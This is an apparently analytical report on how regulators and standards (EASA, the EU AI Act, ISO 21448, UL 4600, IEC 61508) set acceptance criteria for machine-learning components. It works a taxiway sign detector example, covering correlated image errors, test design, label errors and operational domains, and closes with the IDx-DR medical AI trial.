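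Fixing the threshold before the test prevents makers from adjusting it to fit the result. However, the Act does not specify the metric, and a correct figure can be meaningless if the metric is poorly chosen. If only 2% of taxiway images contain a no-entry sign, a detector that never reports a sign is right on 98% of them. Its maker could declare an accuracy of 98%, and an assessor would have to argue that accuracy was not an "appropriate" measure.

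Harmonised standards should make Article 15 more specific. In 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to cover ten subjects, including accuracy and robustness, by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. A draft on quality management went out for public comment in October 2025, but no standard for the Act's high-risk requirements appears to have reached the Official Journal, so makers cannot yet rely on the presumption of conformity. Outsiders also have difficulty following the work because, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), all ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements. The finished standards may not contain many thresholds, since the JRC, like Bisconti and Galisai, doubts that general standards can set them.

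The delay is a main reason for the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June. The obligations for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products with their own safety legislation, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

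Article 108 requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI, but Article 15 does not apply directly to the sign detector. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as a response to the high-risk requirements.

The Omnibus also takes machinery out of the Act's direct application and lets the Commission add requirements for AI under the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. That regulation already requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It is debatable whether this includes a static network, which evolved during training but no longer changes, such as one in a camera system that stops a saw when a hand comes too close.

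### Road vehicles

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards in cars that arise even though nothing has broken. A typical case is a camera system that mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. The standard's term for protection against such hazards is "safety of the intended functionality". Car makers have to look for conditions that trigger such behaviour, including ones they don't yet know about, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

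ISO 21448 distinguishes acceptance criteria from validation targets. An acceptance criterion describes the tolerable risk, so it is closer to what aviation calls a safety objective than to a pass mark for a test. A validation target is the amount of evidence that would support a claim to have met the criterion.

Suppose a maker tolerates one rear-end collision caused by needless emergency braking per 10 million kilometres. If one needless braking in a hundred leads to a collision, the car may brake needlessly once per 100,000 kilometres. The validation target would then be about 300,000 kilometres of representative driving without any needless emergency braking, which by a common statistical rule would support that rate at the 95% confidence level.

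The maker chooses both numbers and has to justify them. ISO 21448 mentions several principles for doing so, such as requiring a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. An assessor can check the arithmetic easily, but the estimate of one collision per hundred brakings and the choice of roads are easier to dispute.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies this approach to AI in vehicles. ISO can publish a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster and with less consensus than a full standard. Under ISO/PAS 8800, makers derive requirements for the AI and its data from the vehicle's safety requirements, and finish with an assurance argument. The document does not set a general error limit. PRISSMA's *Integration of IA Specifications into Design Standards*, from a French research project, similarly separates requirements for AI components, vehicles and whole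 mobility systems, and begins to define requirements for tests in simulation, on closed sites and on real roads.

The American standard UL 4600, whose third edition dates from 2023, goes further towards the goal-based approach. It requires a safety case for an autonomous vehicle and gives long lists of topics that the case must address, though makers may explain why some do not apply. Makers define and track "safety performance indicators", but choose the thresholds themselves. An assessor can at least use the lists to check objectively whether the case has left out a topic.

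The United Nations rules contain more specific criteria. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. One requirement concerns a slower car that cuts in from the next lane. The system must avoid a collision if the sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds and the time to collision, when the other car enters the lane, satisfies

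$$\text{TTC}>\frac{v_{rel}}{2\times 6\ \text{m/s}^2}+0.35\ \text{s}$$

where $v_{rel}$ is the difference in speed. If the car is closing at 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second, it must avoid every such collision with more than about 1.2 seconds to spare. The regulator sets this limit, and two competent test teams should reach the same verdict on the same manoeuvre.

The rule can be this clear because it concerns the behaviour of the whole car in a narrow situation, whether or not the car contains a neural network. But a test track can present only a small sample of cut-ins, and a network may fail on an unusual vehicle that the tests did not include. Regulation No. 157 therefore also requires an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety.

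In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving in general, which could take effect in 2027 at the earliest. The draft relies mostly on a safety case, audits and reports on vehicles in service, because no list of manoeuvres could cover every road.

The European Union has come closest to publishing an overall number. Its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on existing accident data. The manufacturer still has to work out what this limit implies for a component such as a pedestrian detector.

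### Industrial equipment

IEC 61508 is the general standard for industrial electronic safety systems, and many sector standards build on it. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), and each level sets a maximum failure rate, unlike aviation's software levels. For functions that operate continuously or frequently, SIL 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Each further level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 requires fewer than one per 100 million hours. For functions that operate rarely, such as an emergency shutdown, the limits range from one failure in 10 demands at SIL 1 to one in 10,000 at SIL 4.

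The failure-rate calculation for these bands covers random hardware failures, so the bands are not sufficient criteria for a learned component. For software, IEC 61508 prescribes development techniques that become more rigorous with the SIL, much as DO-178C does. In the saw example, the camera and processor could satisfy the hardware calculation for SIL 2 while the network missed one hand in twenty, because the calculation doesn't include the network's detection errors. In its tables of software techniques, IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence for fault correction at SIL 2 and above, but it gives no method for assessing a trained network.

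ISO and IEC began to fill this gap with a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in January 2024. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I technology can meet existing functional safety standards as it is. Class II cannot fully meet them, but developers can make up the difference with additional methods. For Class III, no known set of methods is sufficient. Developers would probably aim for Class II with a deep network such as the sign detector, and the argument would then be about which additional methods are enough. A technical report contains no requirements, so nobody can claim conformity with it.

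The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is intended to supply criteria for certifying AI components. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples, and drafts circulated in 2025. Like other general standards, it will probably leave error limits to the maker or to sector standards.

### The regimes compared

Regulators set their own numerical limits only for very broad measures, such as deaths per hour, or very narrow ones, such as the time to collision when another vehicle cuts in. The model's error rates fall in between, and under almost every document the manufacturer proposes a limit for them and an assessor decides whether to accept it. The table is current to early December 2026 and gives the latest known stage for documents still in preparation.

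| Document | Status | What the applicant must measure | Who sets the threshold | What the assessor has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Guidance since March 2024; can bind through special conditions | Data quality, performance, generalisation, stability, robustness | Applicant | Whether the limits follow from the hazard and the data cover the domain |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal; responses to comments outstanding in September 2026 | Evidence on AI assurance, human factors and ethics | Probably the applicant | How general requirements apply to a particular function |
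| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft; comments closed in August 2026 | Extends the guidance to more techniques and to advanced automation | Probably the applicant | Also how to assure operation without a human user present |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft; target date 31 December 2026 | Evidence on the development process and the model | Open until publication | How far sound development can stand in for measured performance |
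| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | In force; high-risk obligations start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Maker, before testing | Whether metrics and levels are "appropriate" |
| ISO 21448 | Published 2022; voluntary unless a rule or contract requires it | Remaining risk from functional shortcomings | Maker | Assumptions behind the risk limit and the choice of test conditions |
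| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published 2024; voluntary | Fulfilment of safety requirements for the AI and its data | Maker | Strength of the assurance argument |
| UL 4600 | Third edition 2023; voluntary | Safety performance indicators chosen for the vehicle | Maker | Quality of the safety case |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | In force since 2021 | Behaviour of the whole car in specified situations | Regulator | Whether the tests and the audit cover enough situations |
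| IEC 61508 | Second edition 2010; voluntary unless a rule or contract requires it | Hardware failure rate; development techniques for software | Standard, once a risk analysis has set the SIL | Whether the SIL is right and how to treat a trained network |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Drafts circulated in 2025 | Functional safety of systems that contain AI | Probably the maker or sector standards | Which additional methods are enough |

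## Deriving the required performance from the hazard

To judge whether an applicant's limit on model errors follows from the hazard, an assessor needs to see every step of the derivation. EASA outlines such a derivation in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper. Pai carries one out for the sign detector and concludes that the network may miss at most 10% of the images that show a sign. The arithmetic is correct, but the 10% limit is strict enough only if misses in successive images are almost unrelated, and there are good reasons to think they aren't.

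### EASA's nine steps

Objective SA-01 in EASA's paper calls for a safety assessment that covers whatever machine learning changes. For working out the safety requirements and the associated probabilities, EASA suggests nine steps:

1. Describe exactly what goes into the model and what comes out, along with the conventional processing before and after it.
2. List the ways in which the component can fail, and how anyone could detect each failure.
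3. Choose performance metrics and make a first estimate of the thresholds that would meet the safety objectives.
4. Work out how the metrics translate into a probability for each failure.
5. Bound the generalisation gap and add a margin to the thresholds to cover it.
6. Recalculate the failure probabilities with the margin included.
7. Work out how the post-processing changes those probabilities.
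8. Find the conditions in which the model's errors are unusually high and deal with them, for instance by changing the architecture or restricting the use.
9. Write down the safety requirements that follow.

For the sign detector, the failures in step 2 are missing a sign and detecting one that isn't there. The obvious metric for missed signs is the miss rate per image, and the post-processing is the rule that combines 12 images.

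An applicant may have to repeat some of these steps. If the margin in step 5 makes the threshold unattainable, EASA suggests constraining the training to get a tighter bound, or changing the system around the model. A lower taxiing speed, for example, would give the sign detector time to collect more images.

EASA wants the metrics to provide a conservative estimate of each failure's probability, but acknowledges that relating probabilities in machine learning to safety analysis is difficult and needs further research. Some engineers doubt that a trained model has a failure rate. Pai (2023) called the question controversial in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, a message to a system safety mailing list, and thought EASA was contradicting itself by accepting failure rates for learned models but not for other software. The later derivation for the sign detector nevertheless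 assigns the network a failure probability.

A miss rate alone does not satisfy SA-01, which also requires the applicant to assign assurance levels, provide for inputs from outside the operational domain, and verify that the finished system meets the derived requirements. If the design duplicates a function to make it more reliable, EASA advises the applicant to check that the copies' errors are uncorrelated.

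EASA illustrates the guidance with a landing aid from Daedalean, a Swiss company. A network locates the corners of the runway in a camera image, and ordinary software uses them to work out where the aircraft is. The developers set conditions on how the errors may be distributed over a sequence of images, because a simple miss rate would not be very informative when a corner can be slightly or badly misplaced. They also analysed how an error in the network's output shifts the estimated position. But the example lacks a complete set of requirements, which EASA says would be central to a real assessment. Pai likewise found that the guidance doesn't explain how a model's limits should follow from a safety objective.

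### From the alert to a single sign

Pai takes the example and its safety budget from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* by Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024). Both analyses use a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an unwanted event down into the failures that could cause it.

The top event in Pai's tree is a malfunction of the alert, meaning that the system either alerts when there is no sign or fails to alert when there is one. The cause may lie in the cockpit warning system, the controller, the hardware or the learned component. Following aviation practice, Pai leaves out mistakes in conventional software. Pai also corrects the earlier tree by Dmitriev and colleagues, which treated a missing alert as equivalent to a loss of the alert function. An alert can be missing while all the equipment is working, because the network doesn't recognise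 the sign.

Over an average flight of four hours, the safety objective of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour is about 4 in 1,000. The fault tree allocates a tenth of this, or 4 in 10,000 per flight, to signs missed by the learned component. An aircraft encounters two no-entry signs on an average flight, so the limit for each sign is 2 in 10,000. Pai states this limit per taxi operation, which is equivalent if the aircraft encounters one sign on the way to the runway and one on the way back.

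The limit depends on how many signs a flight passes. At an airport where a flight typically passes eight no-entry signs, the same budget would allow only 5 misses per 100,000 signs.

Pai also assumes that the camera works, that the images arrive uncorrupted and in order, that the pre-processing adds nothing misleading, and that nothing else in view could be mistaken for a no-entry sign. An assessor would want evidence for each assumption, and the last one would be hard to defend at many airports.

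### From a sign to a single image

The confirmation rule needs a detection in at least 6 of 12 images, so the component misses a sign when the network misses it in 7 or more. Let $p$ be the probability that the network misses the sign in any one image. If the images fail independently of one another, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution, and

$$\Pr(\text{sign missed})=\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}\,p^{i}(1-p)^{12-i}$$

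Each term is the probability of exactly $i$ misses. The factor $p^{i}(1-p)^{12-i}$ is the probability of one particular pattern, such as misses in the first seven images and detections in the last five. The factor $\binom{12}{i}$ is the number of patterns with $i$ misses, which is 792 for seven misses.

The result reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 when $p$ is about 0.124, so this is the largest tolerable miss rate per image. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1. At that rate the formula gives about 5 missed signs in 100,000, a quarter of the limit. The miss rate per sign is much lower than the rate per image because the component misses a sign only if the network misses at least seven images in the same set of 12.

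The confirmation rule has a large effect on what the network must achieve. The formula allows a miss rate of about 17% if the rule requires 5 detections, but only about 8.3% if it requires 7. Dmitriev and colleagues chose 5 detections and a miss rate of up to 19%. According to Pai, they used a Poisson distribution instead of the binomial, with little justification. Under the binomial formula, their combination misses about 4 signs in 10,000, twice the limit. The two teams therefore started from the same hazard and the same budget but set limits of 19% and 10% for the network. The limits differ partly because the teams chose different rules and partly because they used different distributions, so an assessor who saw only the limits could not tell which was sound.

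Pai turns the result into ten requirements, several of which express the same limit in two ways. The most important for the network are that its true miss rate in operation must be at most 0.124 and its measured miss rate in testing at most 0.1. The 2.4-percentage-point difference is the margin that EASA asks for in step 5, in case the test images are easier than the real ones. Pai uses half of this margin as the tolerance when calculating that the team needs about 26,400 independent test images.

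One of the ten requirements is harder to interpret. It limits the "tolerable miss ratio", the share of misses in a set of 12 images, to 0.187. Pai gets this figure by adding one standard deviation to the average number of misses at $p=0.1$, which is 1.2, and dividing by 12. If the limit applies to every set, three misses are too many, even though the confirmation rule allows six. By the binomial formula, a network with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 would exceed the limit in about one set in nine while satisfying the other requirements.

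### When the images fail together

The 12 images come from one camera approaching one sign in little more than a second. If the sun is behind the sign or snow covers half of it in the first image, the same will be true in the twelfth.

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report by EASA and Daedalean, describes two ways in which errors can arise in a sequence of images. Sometimes a network fails on an isolated image, and changing a single pixel might be enough to correct the output. The network is then no more likely to fail on the next image than on any other. But if the aircraft is in conditions that are intrinsically difficult or that the training data hardly covered, an error on one image makes an error on the next more likely, and the binomial formula no longer applies.

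Pai does not calculate how much this matters, but it can be calculated. In the extreme case, the network either detects the sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12, so the confirmation rule provides no protection. With a miss rate of 0.1 per image, the component then misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit.

A less extreme calculation uses the beta-binomial model, which gives every approach to a sign its own miss rate. These rates vary around an average $p$ according to a beta distribution, and within each approach the images fail independently. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two images from the same approach, the probability of exactly $i$ misses is

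$$\Pr(M=i)=\binom{12}{i}\frac{B(i+\alpha,\;12-i+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},\qquad \alpha=\frac{p(1-\rho)}{\rho},\quad \beta=\frac{(1-p)(1-\rho)}{\rho}$$

where $B$ is the beta function. With $p=0.1$ and $\rho=0.1$, $\alpha$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 8.1. On most approaches the network then does better than average, but on roughly one in 20 it misses more than 30% of the images. Adding up the probabilities for 7 to 12 misses gives 0.0081, about 40 times the limit. The table shows the result for other correlations, with the miss rate per image fixed at the required 0.1.

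| Correlation between images | Probability of missing the sign | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.00005 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.00018 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.0081 | 41 |
| 0.3 | 0.044 | 220 |
| 1 (all fail together) | 0.1 | 500 |

The requirement of 0.1 keeps the component within the limit only if the correlation is below about 0.011. At a correlation of 0.1, the network would have to miss fewer than 0.9% of images. This correlation is illustrative, not measured, but it doesn't seem high for images taken a tenth of a second apart. The beta distribution is also only one way to model the variation between approaches.

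### How far Pai's defence reaches

Pai acknowledges that the images are correlated, so they do not meet the binomial formula's condition of independence. It responds that the formula serves only to specify the requirements, and that the team must verify them by testing the component on realistic, correlated data. Pai also argues that the requirements meet the safety objective "by construction". It reasons that the best possible component is always right, the worst is always wrong, and random failure lies between them. Pai concludes that limits derived from random failure represent the worst tolerable case, so any component that meets them will also meet the objective.

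The first argument is good, provided that the team tests all ten requirements. One of them is the limit of 2 in 10,000 for the whole component. If the team tests that limit on complete approaches to many different signs, any correlation will affect the results. The independence assumption will then have done no harm, because the team will have used it only to choose a training target.

The second argument fails if the only evidence is a miss rate per image. A network that misses the same tenth of all signs in every image where they appear satisfies the limit of 0.1 but exceeds the objective by a factor of 500. Random failure lies between perfection and constant failure, as do many correlated failure patterns that are far more dangerous.

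The requirement for the whole component takes much more data to test than the one for single images, so an applicant may test only single images and rely on the formula for the rest. An assessor can guard against this by asking for results grouped by approach. If most misses come from a few approaches, the formula is too optimistic. The assessor can also use these results to estimate the correlation and put it into the calculation above.

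### Conditions hidden by the average

The per-image miss rate and the generalisation error are both averages over all the conditions in the test. EASA warns applicants to take this into account when they use average errors in a safety assessment. Cima and colleagues recommend calculating the average separately for different parts of the operational domain, to find any part where performance is poor despite a good overall average.

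Suppose that one approach in ten is into a low sun, where the network misses the sign in half the images, and that it misses the sign in 5.6% of images in other conditions. The overall miss rate per image is 10%, exactly as required. In low sun, however, the component misses 39% of signs, even if the images there fail independently. Averaged over all approaches, it misses nearly 4% of signs, almost 200 times the limit. Practically all of these misses occur in low sun, where the pilots probably also find the sign hardest to see.

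Step 8 of EASA's procedure is meant to catch this. The developers could collect more low-sun images and retrain the network, or the airline could switch the function off when the sun is low. The applicant could also propose a separate limit for each important condition, and this detector would fail the one for low sun.

But separate limits help only with conditions somebody has thought of. If one sign in 5,000 has an unusual design that the network never recognises, those signs account for all of the permitted 2 failures in 10,000. They would add only 0.02 percentage points to the miss rate per image, too little for any realistic test to detect.

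Pai relies heavily on the description of the operational domain. Pai argues that when a network fails on abnormal inputs, the domain was usually defined too narrowly, and that developers should count these failures towards the same 0.124 instead of treating robustness separately. How to divide the 0.124 between normal and abnormal inputs is still an open question.

### False alerts

The derivation covers only taxiing past a real sign, so it sets no limit on false alerts. Pai admits that this makes the requirements too optimistic and plans to extend the model.

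The omission matters partly because the aircraft has many more opportunities for a false alert than for a missed sign. It meets two no-entry signs per flight, but the camera runs for the entire taxi. A set of 12 images takes about 1.2 seconds, so ten minutes of taxiing contain about 500 sets. If the network wrongly reported a sign in one image out of ten, and the errors were independent, the rule would confirm a false sign in about 5 sets out of 10,000. The crew would then get a false alert on nearly a quarter of such taxis. The objective for false alerts is as strict as the one for missing alerts, so an error rate acceptable for misses would be far too high for false detections.

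If both error rates are 10% and errors are independent between images, lowering the confirmation threshold from 6 detections to 5 would cut missed signs from 50 to about 3 per million but multiply false confirmations by eight. An applicant who reports only missed signs could therefore make the component look safer by choosing a threshold that repeatedly interrupts the crew with false confirmations.

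False alerts can also be the more serious failure. Cima and colleagues assessed a system that warns pilots of other aircraft. They rated a loss of the system as minor if it notifies the crew, but rated false alerts about traffic on the ground as major during take-off or landing, when the crew is already busy. They gave the most severe rating, hazardous, to failures that leave the crew unaware of a real threat.

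### The objective at the top

The calculation starts by classifying the failure as minor, and that classification depends on how the aircraft uses the detector. Slides from the *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications* project at TUM's Institute of Flight System Dynamics assign different assurance levels to the same kind of sign classifier for three uses. The classifier needs level D if it only announces signs to a pilot, level C if it can also make an emergency stop that the pilot can override, and level A or B if it supports an aircraft that taxis without a pilot.

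Classifying a missed sign as minor also relies on pilots continuing to look for signs themselves. Cima and colleagues state a similar assumption for their traffic system, that crews will not become less alert because of it. That assumption is doubtful for any aid that works well almost all the time, and EASA lists complacency as a risk even for a system that only suggests radio frequencies. If pilots came to depend on the sign alert, a missed sign could be a major failure, for which the limit is 100 times stricter.

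The next table applies Pai's formula to the stricter objectives, with the same 6-of-12 rule and the same share of the budget for missed signs.

| Severity of a missed sign | Limit per sign | Tolerable miss rate per image, if images are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 2 in 10,000 | 12.4% |
| Major | 2 in 1 million | 6.1% |
| Hazardous | 2 in 100 million | 3.1% |
| Catastrophic | 2 in 10 billion | 1.6% |

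From the first row to the last, the limit becomes a million times stricter, yet the tolerable miss rate per image falls only by a factor of about eight. Taken at face value, the last row means that a network could miss one image in 60 and still be safe enough to keep a pilotless aircraft out of a prohibited area, which is hard to believe. The formula multiplies at least seven small probabilities together, so a modest improvement in each appears to make the system far safer. If the network fails on all the images together, there is no such gain, and it has to meet the limit in the middle column on every image.

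## Writing the criterion

An assessor can't tell from the limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000 what to test, whether a late detection counts as a success, or whether to discard recordings with glare. A complete criterion must settle these questions before testing by specifying the quantity, the unit of exposure, the operational domain, the source and independence of the test data, the ground truth (the reference answers for scoring), the scoring rule, the threshold, the confidence level, minimum results for subgroups, the permitted exclusions and the number of attempts.

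### Repairing a weak requirement

Take the requirement "The system shall detect signs reliably in all normal conditions."

"Reliably" has to become a quantity with a unit. Misses per image are the easiest to count, but they can cluster, so a better measure is the share of approaches to a sign in which the component never confirms it. Without a stated unit, "99.98% reliable" could refer to images, signs, flights or hours.

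A better version is "The component shall fail to confirm a no-entry sign in fewer than 2 of 10,000 approaches." It fixes a quantity, a unit and a threshold, and is close to the first of Pai's ten requirements. Pai specified what the detector must achieve and left most of the testing rules open.

If the criterion covers "all normal conditions" and the sign detector fails in heavy rain, the applicant can argue that heavy rain isn't normal. The criterion should therefore refer to a written description of the operating domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) proposes a table in which each row includes or excludes a range of values for an attribute of the scenery, the environment or moving objects. For the sign detector, one row might include rain up to 10 millimetres per hour and another might exclude signs with snow on them. The description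 is complete only if it covers every safety-relevant attribute, which nobody can confirm from the table alone.

The criterion should define "detect" precisely enough for someone to score a recording. Pai counts an image as a hit only if the network gives the right label and draws a correct box around the sign, but the ten requirements don't specify how closely the box must fit. The timing of the detection matters more than the fit of the box. At full taxiing speed the aircraft needs about 66 metres to stop, so a confirmation at 40 metres comes too late. The scoring rule should count it as a miss, even though the component detected the sign.

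The choice of recordings can also determine the result. Successive video images are nearly identical, so if a team splits them at random between training and testing, it will test the network on near copies of its training data. Keeping all images from each airport in the same set prevents this. The number of different signs also matters, because 15,000 approaches to the same 20 signs provide little evidence of how the network will perform on a new one.

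Small tests are easy to pass by luck. A detector that misses 4 signs in 10,000, twice the limit, has a 45% chance of completing 2,000 approaches without a miss. If the criterion also requires 95% confidence, the shortest test a detector can pass is about 15,000 approaches with no misses.

An average over all those approaches can still hide poor performance in a dangerous condition such as low sun, so important conditions need their own limits. Exclusions can also distort the result. An engineer who reviews the misses will find plausible reasons to discard many of them, such as glare or a dirty lens, while successes under the same glare still count. Somebody should therefore apply the exclusion rules before seeing the detector's output. If the team is allowed to keep repeating the test, the detector may eventually pass by chance.

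The table gives one possible result. The threshold and the stopping distance follow from Pai's figures, and the other numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Wording for the sign detector |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of no-entry signs that the component fails to confirm |
| Unit of exposure | One approach to one sign |
| Operational domain | The airports, sign designs, weather, light and speeds in Annex A |
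| Test data | At least 15,000 approaches at airports that supplied no training data, with at most 20 approaches per sign; an independent laboratory keeps the recordings sealed until the test |
| Ground truth | Surveyed position of every sign, combined with the recorded position of the aircraft |
| Scoring rule | A confirmation counts only if the aircraft is still at least 67 metres from the sign |
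| Threshold | Fewer than 2 misses per 10,000 approaches |
| Confidence level | 95%, by the method in the test plan |
| Subgroups | Fewer than 1 miss per 100 approaches in each condition listed in Annex A, at the same confidence level |
| Exclusions | Camera faults only, logged before scoring; more than 1% of approaches excluded makes the test invalid |
| Attempts | One per set of recordings; the applicant must report every attempt |

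Bisconti and Galisai would go further and have makers supply the software environment for the test, so that a third party can rerun it.

Several words in the table still need judgement. Somebody must decide whether a raindrop on the lens is a camera fault or weather, and whether the laboratory is independent if the applicant pays it. The list of conditions with their own limits and the figure of 1 in 100 are also choices. If low sun occurs in 2% of approaches, a miss rate of 1 in 100 in those approaches would use up the overall limit. An assessor can challenge all these choices before the test, when nobody yet knows which answer would favour the applicant.

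### How wrong labels limit the claim

A detector exactly at the limit would miss about 3 signs in 15,000 approaches. If people labelling the recordings by eye mistakenly marked some other sign as no-entry in 0.5% of them, a perfect detector would appear to miss 75 signs. The labels would have to be 25 times more accurate to reduce these false misses to 3, and the perfect detector would still fail a test that permits no misses.

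Rechecking those 75 recordings would clear the detector. But if the team rechecks only apparent misses, it will correct the label errors that lower the detector's score and leave those that raise it. Labellers also miss real signs, probably often in the same glare that makes the detector miss them. When both miss a sign, the label matches the output, so nobody has a reason to recheck it.

Using several labellers can reduce the problem. If three people each get 0.5% wrong, independently of one another, a majority vote is wrong about once in 13,000 approaches. But glare that hides a sign from one labeller may well hide it from the other two, so the real error rate is likely to be higher. The table therefore takes the ground truth from a survey, which doesn't depend on the images, though it may be out of date or list a sign that a parked truck is hiding.

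Label errors matter far less for Pai's limit of 10% per image, where a 0.5% label error rate shifts the result by about half a percentage point. In general, a test can't support a claimed failure rate much lower than the error rate of its labels.

### Making "representative" checkable

EASA expects applicants to use representative data, but a requirement that "the test data shall be representative of the operational domain" is hard to check. It needs to specify which parameters to compare, what to compare them against and how much difference is acceptable.

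The reference could be 12 months of taxi recordings from the airports in the domain. The tolerance is harder to set. Many statistical tests reject a data set only if its difference from the reference is unlikely to be due to chance, so small data sets pass most easily. If 8% of real approaches take place in rain, a set of 30 approaches with none in rain passes at the usual 5% significance level, while a set of 15,000 with 8.5% in rain fails.

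A fixed tolerance avoids this. The requirement could then read:

> For airport, sign design, sun elevation, rain and speed, the share of test approaches in each band of Annex A shall be within 1 percentage point of that band's share in the reference recordings. Each band shall contain at least 300 approaches.

With no misses, about 300 approaches are enough to support a miss rate below 1 in 100 at the 95% confidence level. A condition that makes up 2% of operations would supply exactly 300 of the 15,000 approaches. For rarer conditions, the team has to collect more than their natural share, which breaks the first sentence of the requirement. The criterion can permit this if it also prescribes a correction:

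$$\hat p=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{m_k}{n_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of condition $k$ in service, $n_k$ is the number of test approaches in that condition, and $m_k$ is the number of misses among them. Suppose the team records 2,000 approaches in low sun, with 4 misses, and 13,000 in other conditions, with none. A plain count gives 2.7 misses per 10,000 approaches, which is over the limit. Weighting low sun at its 2% share in service gives 0.4 per 10,000. The criterion has to specify which estimate is compared with the limit.

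The choice of parameters still needs judgement. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) starts from the requirement that test cases cover all "essential" scenarios, and states that nobody can list every conceivable one. A data set can match the reference on sun and rain yet contain no sign with faded paint, because nobody thought to record the paint's condition.

### Deriving the domain from recordings

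Experts usually write the domain by hand, as a range for each parameter. Unless they add further rules, the domain includes every combination of values within those ranges, even combinations that never occur. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates the domain from recorded conditions.

Each recorded condition $x_i$, which for the sign detector could be a particular combination of sun elevation, rain and speed, gets a bell-shaped function $\alpha_i(x)$. The function equals 1 at the recorded point and falls towards 0 with distance. The bells are wider where recordings lie close together and narrower around isolated ones. The method combines them into a single score:

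$$\alpha(x)=1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}\big(1-\alpha_i(x)\big)$$

A condition belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold. The team chooses what share of genuine conditions the boundary may wrongly exclude, such as 10%, and uses recordings it held back to set the threshold accordingly. If the team also has examples from outside the domain, the algorithm narrows the most influential bells until all those examples score low enough. The same recordings and settings always produce the same boundary, whatever order the recordings are in, so two assessors would agree on whether a given condition is inside.

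Christensen and colleagues tried this on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true domain they already knew. More than 99% of the test conditions the method accepted belonged to the domain. But with the 10% setting, it accepted only 59% of the conditions in the domain for vertical manoeuvres and 46% for horizontal ones, because the recordings didn't cover large parts of it. In another experiment, they cut a region out of the vertical data. The smallest convex envelope around the remaining points wrongly accepted 55% of conditions in the missing region, while their method accepted 4%.

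The boundary reflects where data are dense, and Christensen and colleagues state that this doesn't make the conditions inside it safe. The domain includes dangerous conditions that appear in the recordings and excludes harmless ones that don't. The researchers have not yet tested the method under distribution shift or with wrongly labelled samples. Using it for certification also risks circularity, because an applicant that derived the domain from its own test recordings would have a representative test set almost by definition. The recordings should therefore come from actual operations.

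### Rewriting a robustness requirement

The requirement "The detector shall be robust to adverse conditions" doesn't specify which conditions, how severe they may be or what the detector must still achieve. It needs to set an absolute level of performance, either as well as or instead of a limit on how much performance may change. A detector that never detects anything would meet a requirement that only limits the change, such as "No disturbance in Annex B shall turn a detection into a miss."

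For water drops on the lens, it might read:

> The laboratory shall add simulated water drops to 2,000 recorded approaches, at each of the five levels in Annex B. At every level, the component shall miss no more than 4 signs.

Four misses in 2,000 independent approaches support a miss rate below 0.5% with 95% confidence. If drops affect 1% of approaches in service, that rate would add at most 0.5 misses per 10,000 approaches, a quarter of the overall limit. The calculation follows Pai in counting these failures towards the same limit as the others.

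An assessor still has to judge whether the simulated drops resemble real ones, and comparing them with recordings from wet lenses would help. The five levels must also cover the conditions that occur in service.

If the requirement covers every value in a range, as the earlier limit on brightness changes does, the criterion has to require either a mathematical proof or a specified search. Otherwise, assessors who try different values may disagree. If the criterion allows a search, the claim should cover only the values the laboratory tried.

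### The IDx-DR trial

One well-documented numerical criterion for a learned component comes from medicine. On 11 April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. It was the first AI system that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the evidence.

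The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy at ten US primary care practices in 2017. Staff with no experience of photographing eyes received four hours of training. If they couldn't get usable images in three tries, they had to dilate the patient's pupils and could try three more times. An outside company locked the software before the trial and denied the maker access until the data were final.

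To establish the ground truth, certified photographers took wider images with a different camera, and three readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded them by majority vote without seeing the software's output. The main measures were sensitivity (the share of patients with more than mild disease whom the system detected) and specificity (the share of the other patients whom it correctly cleared).

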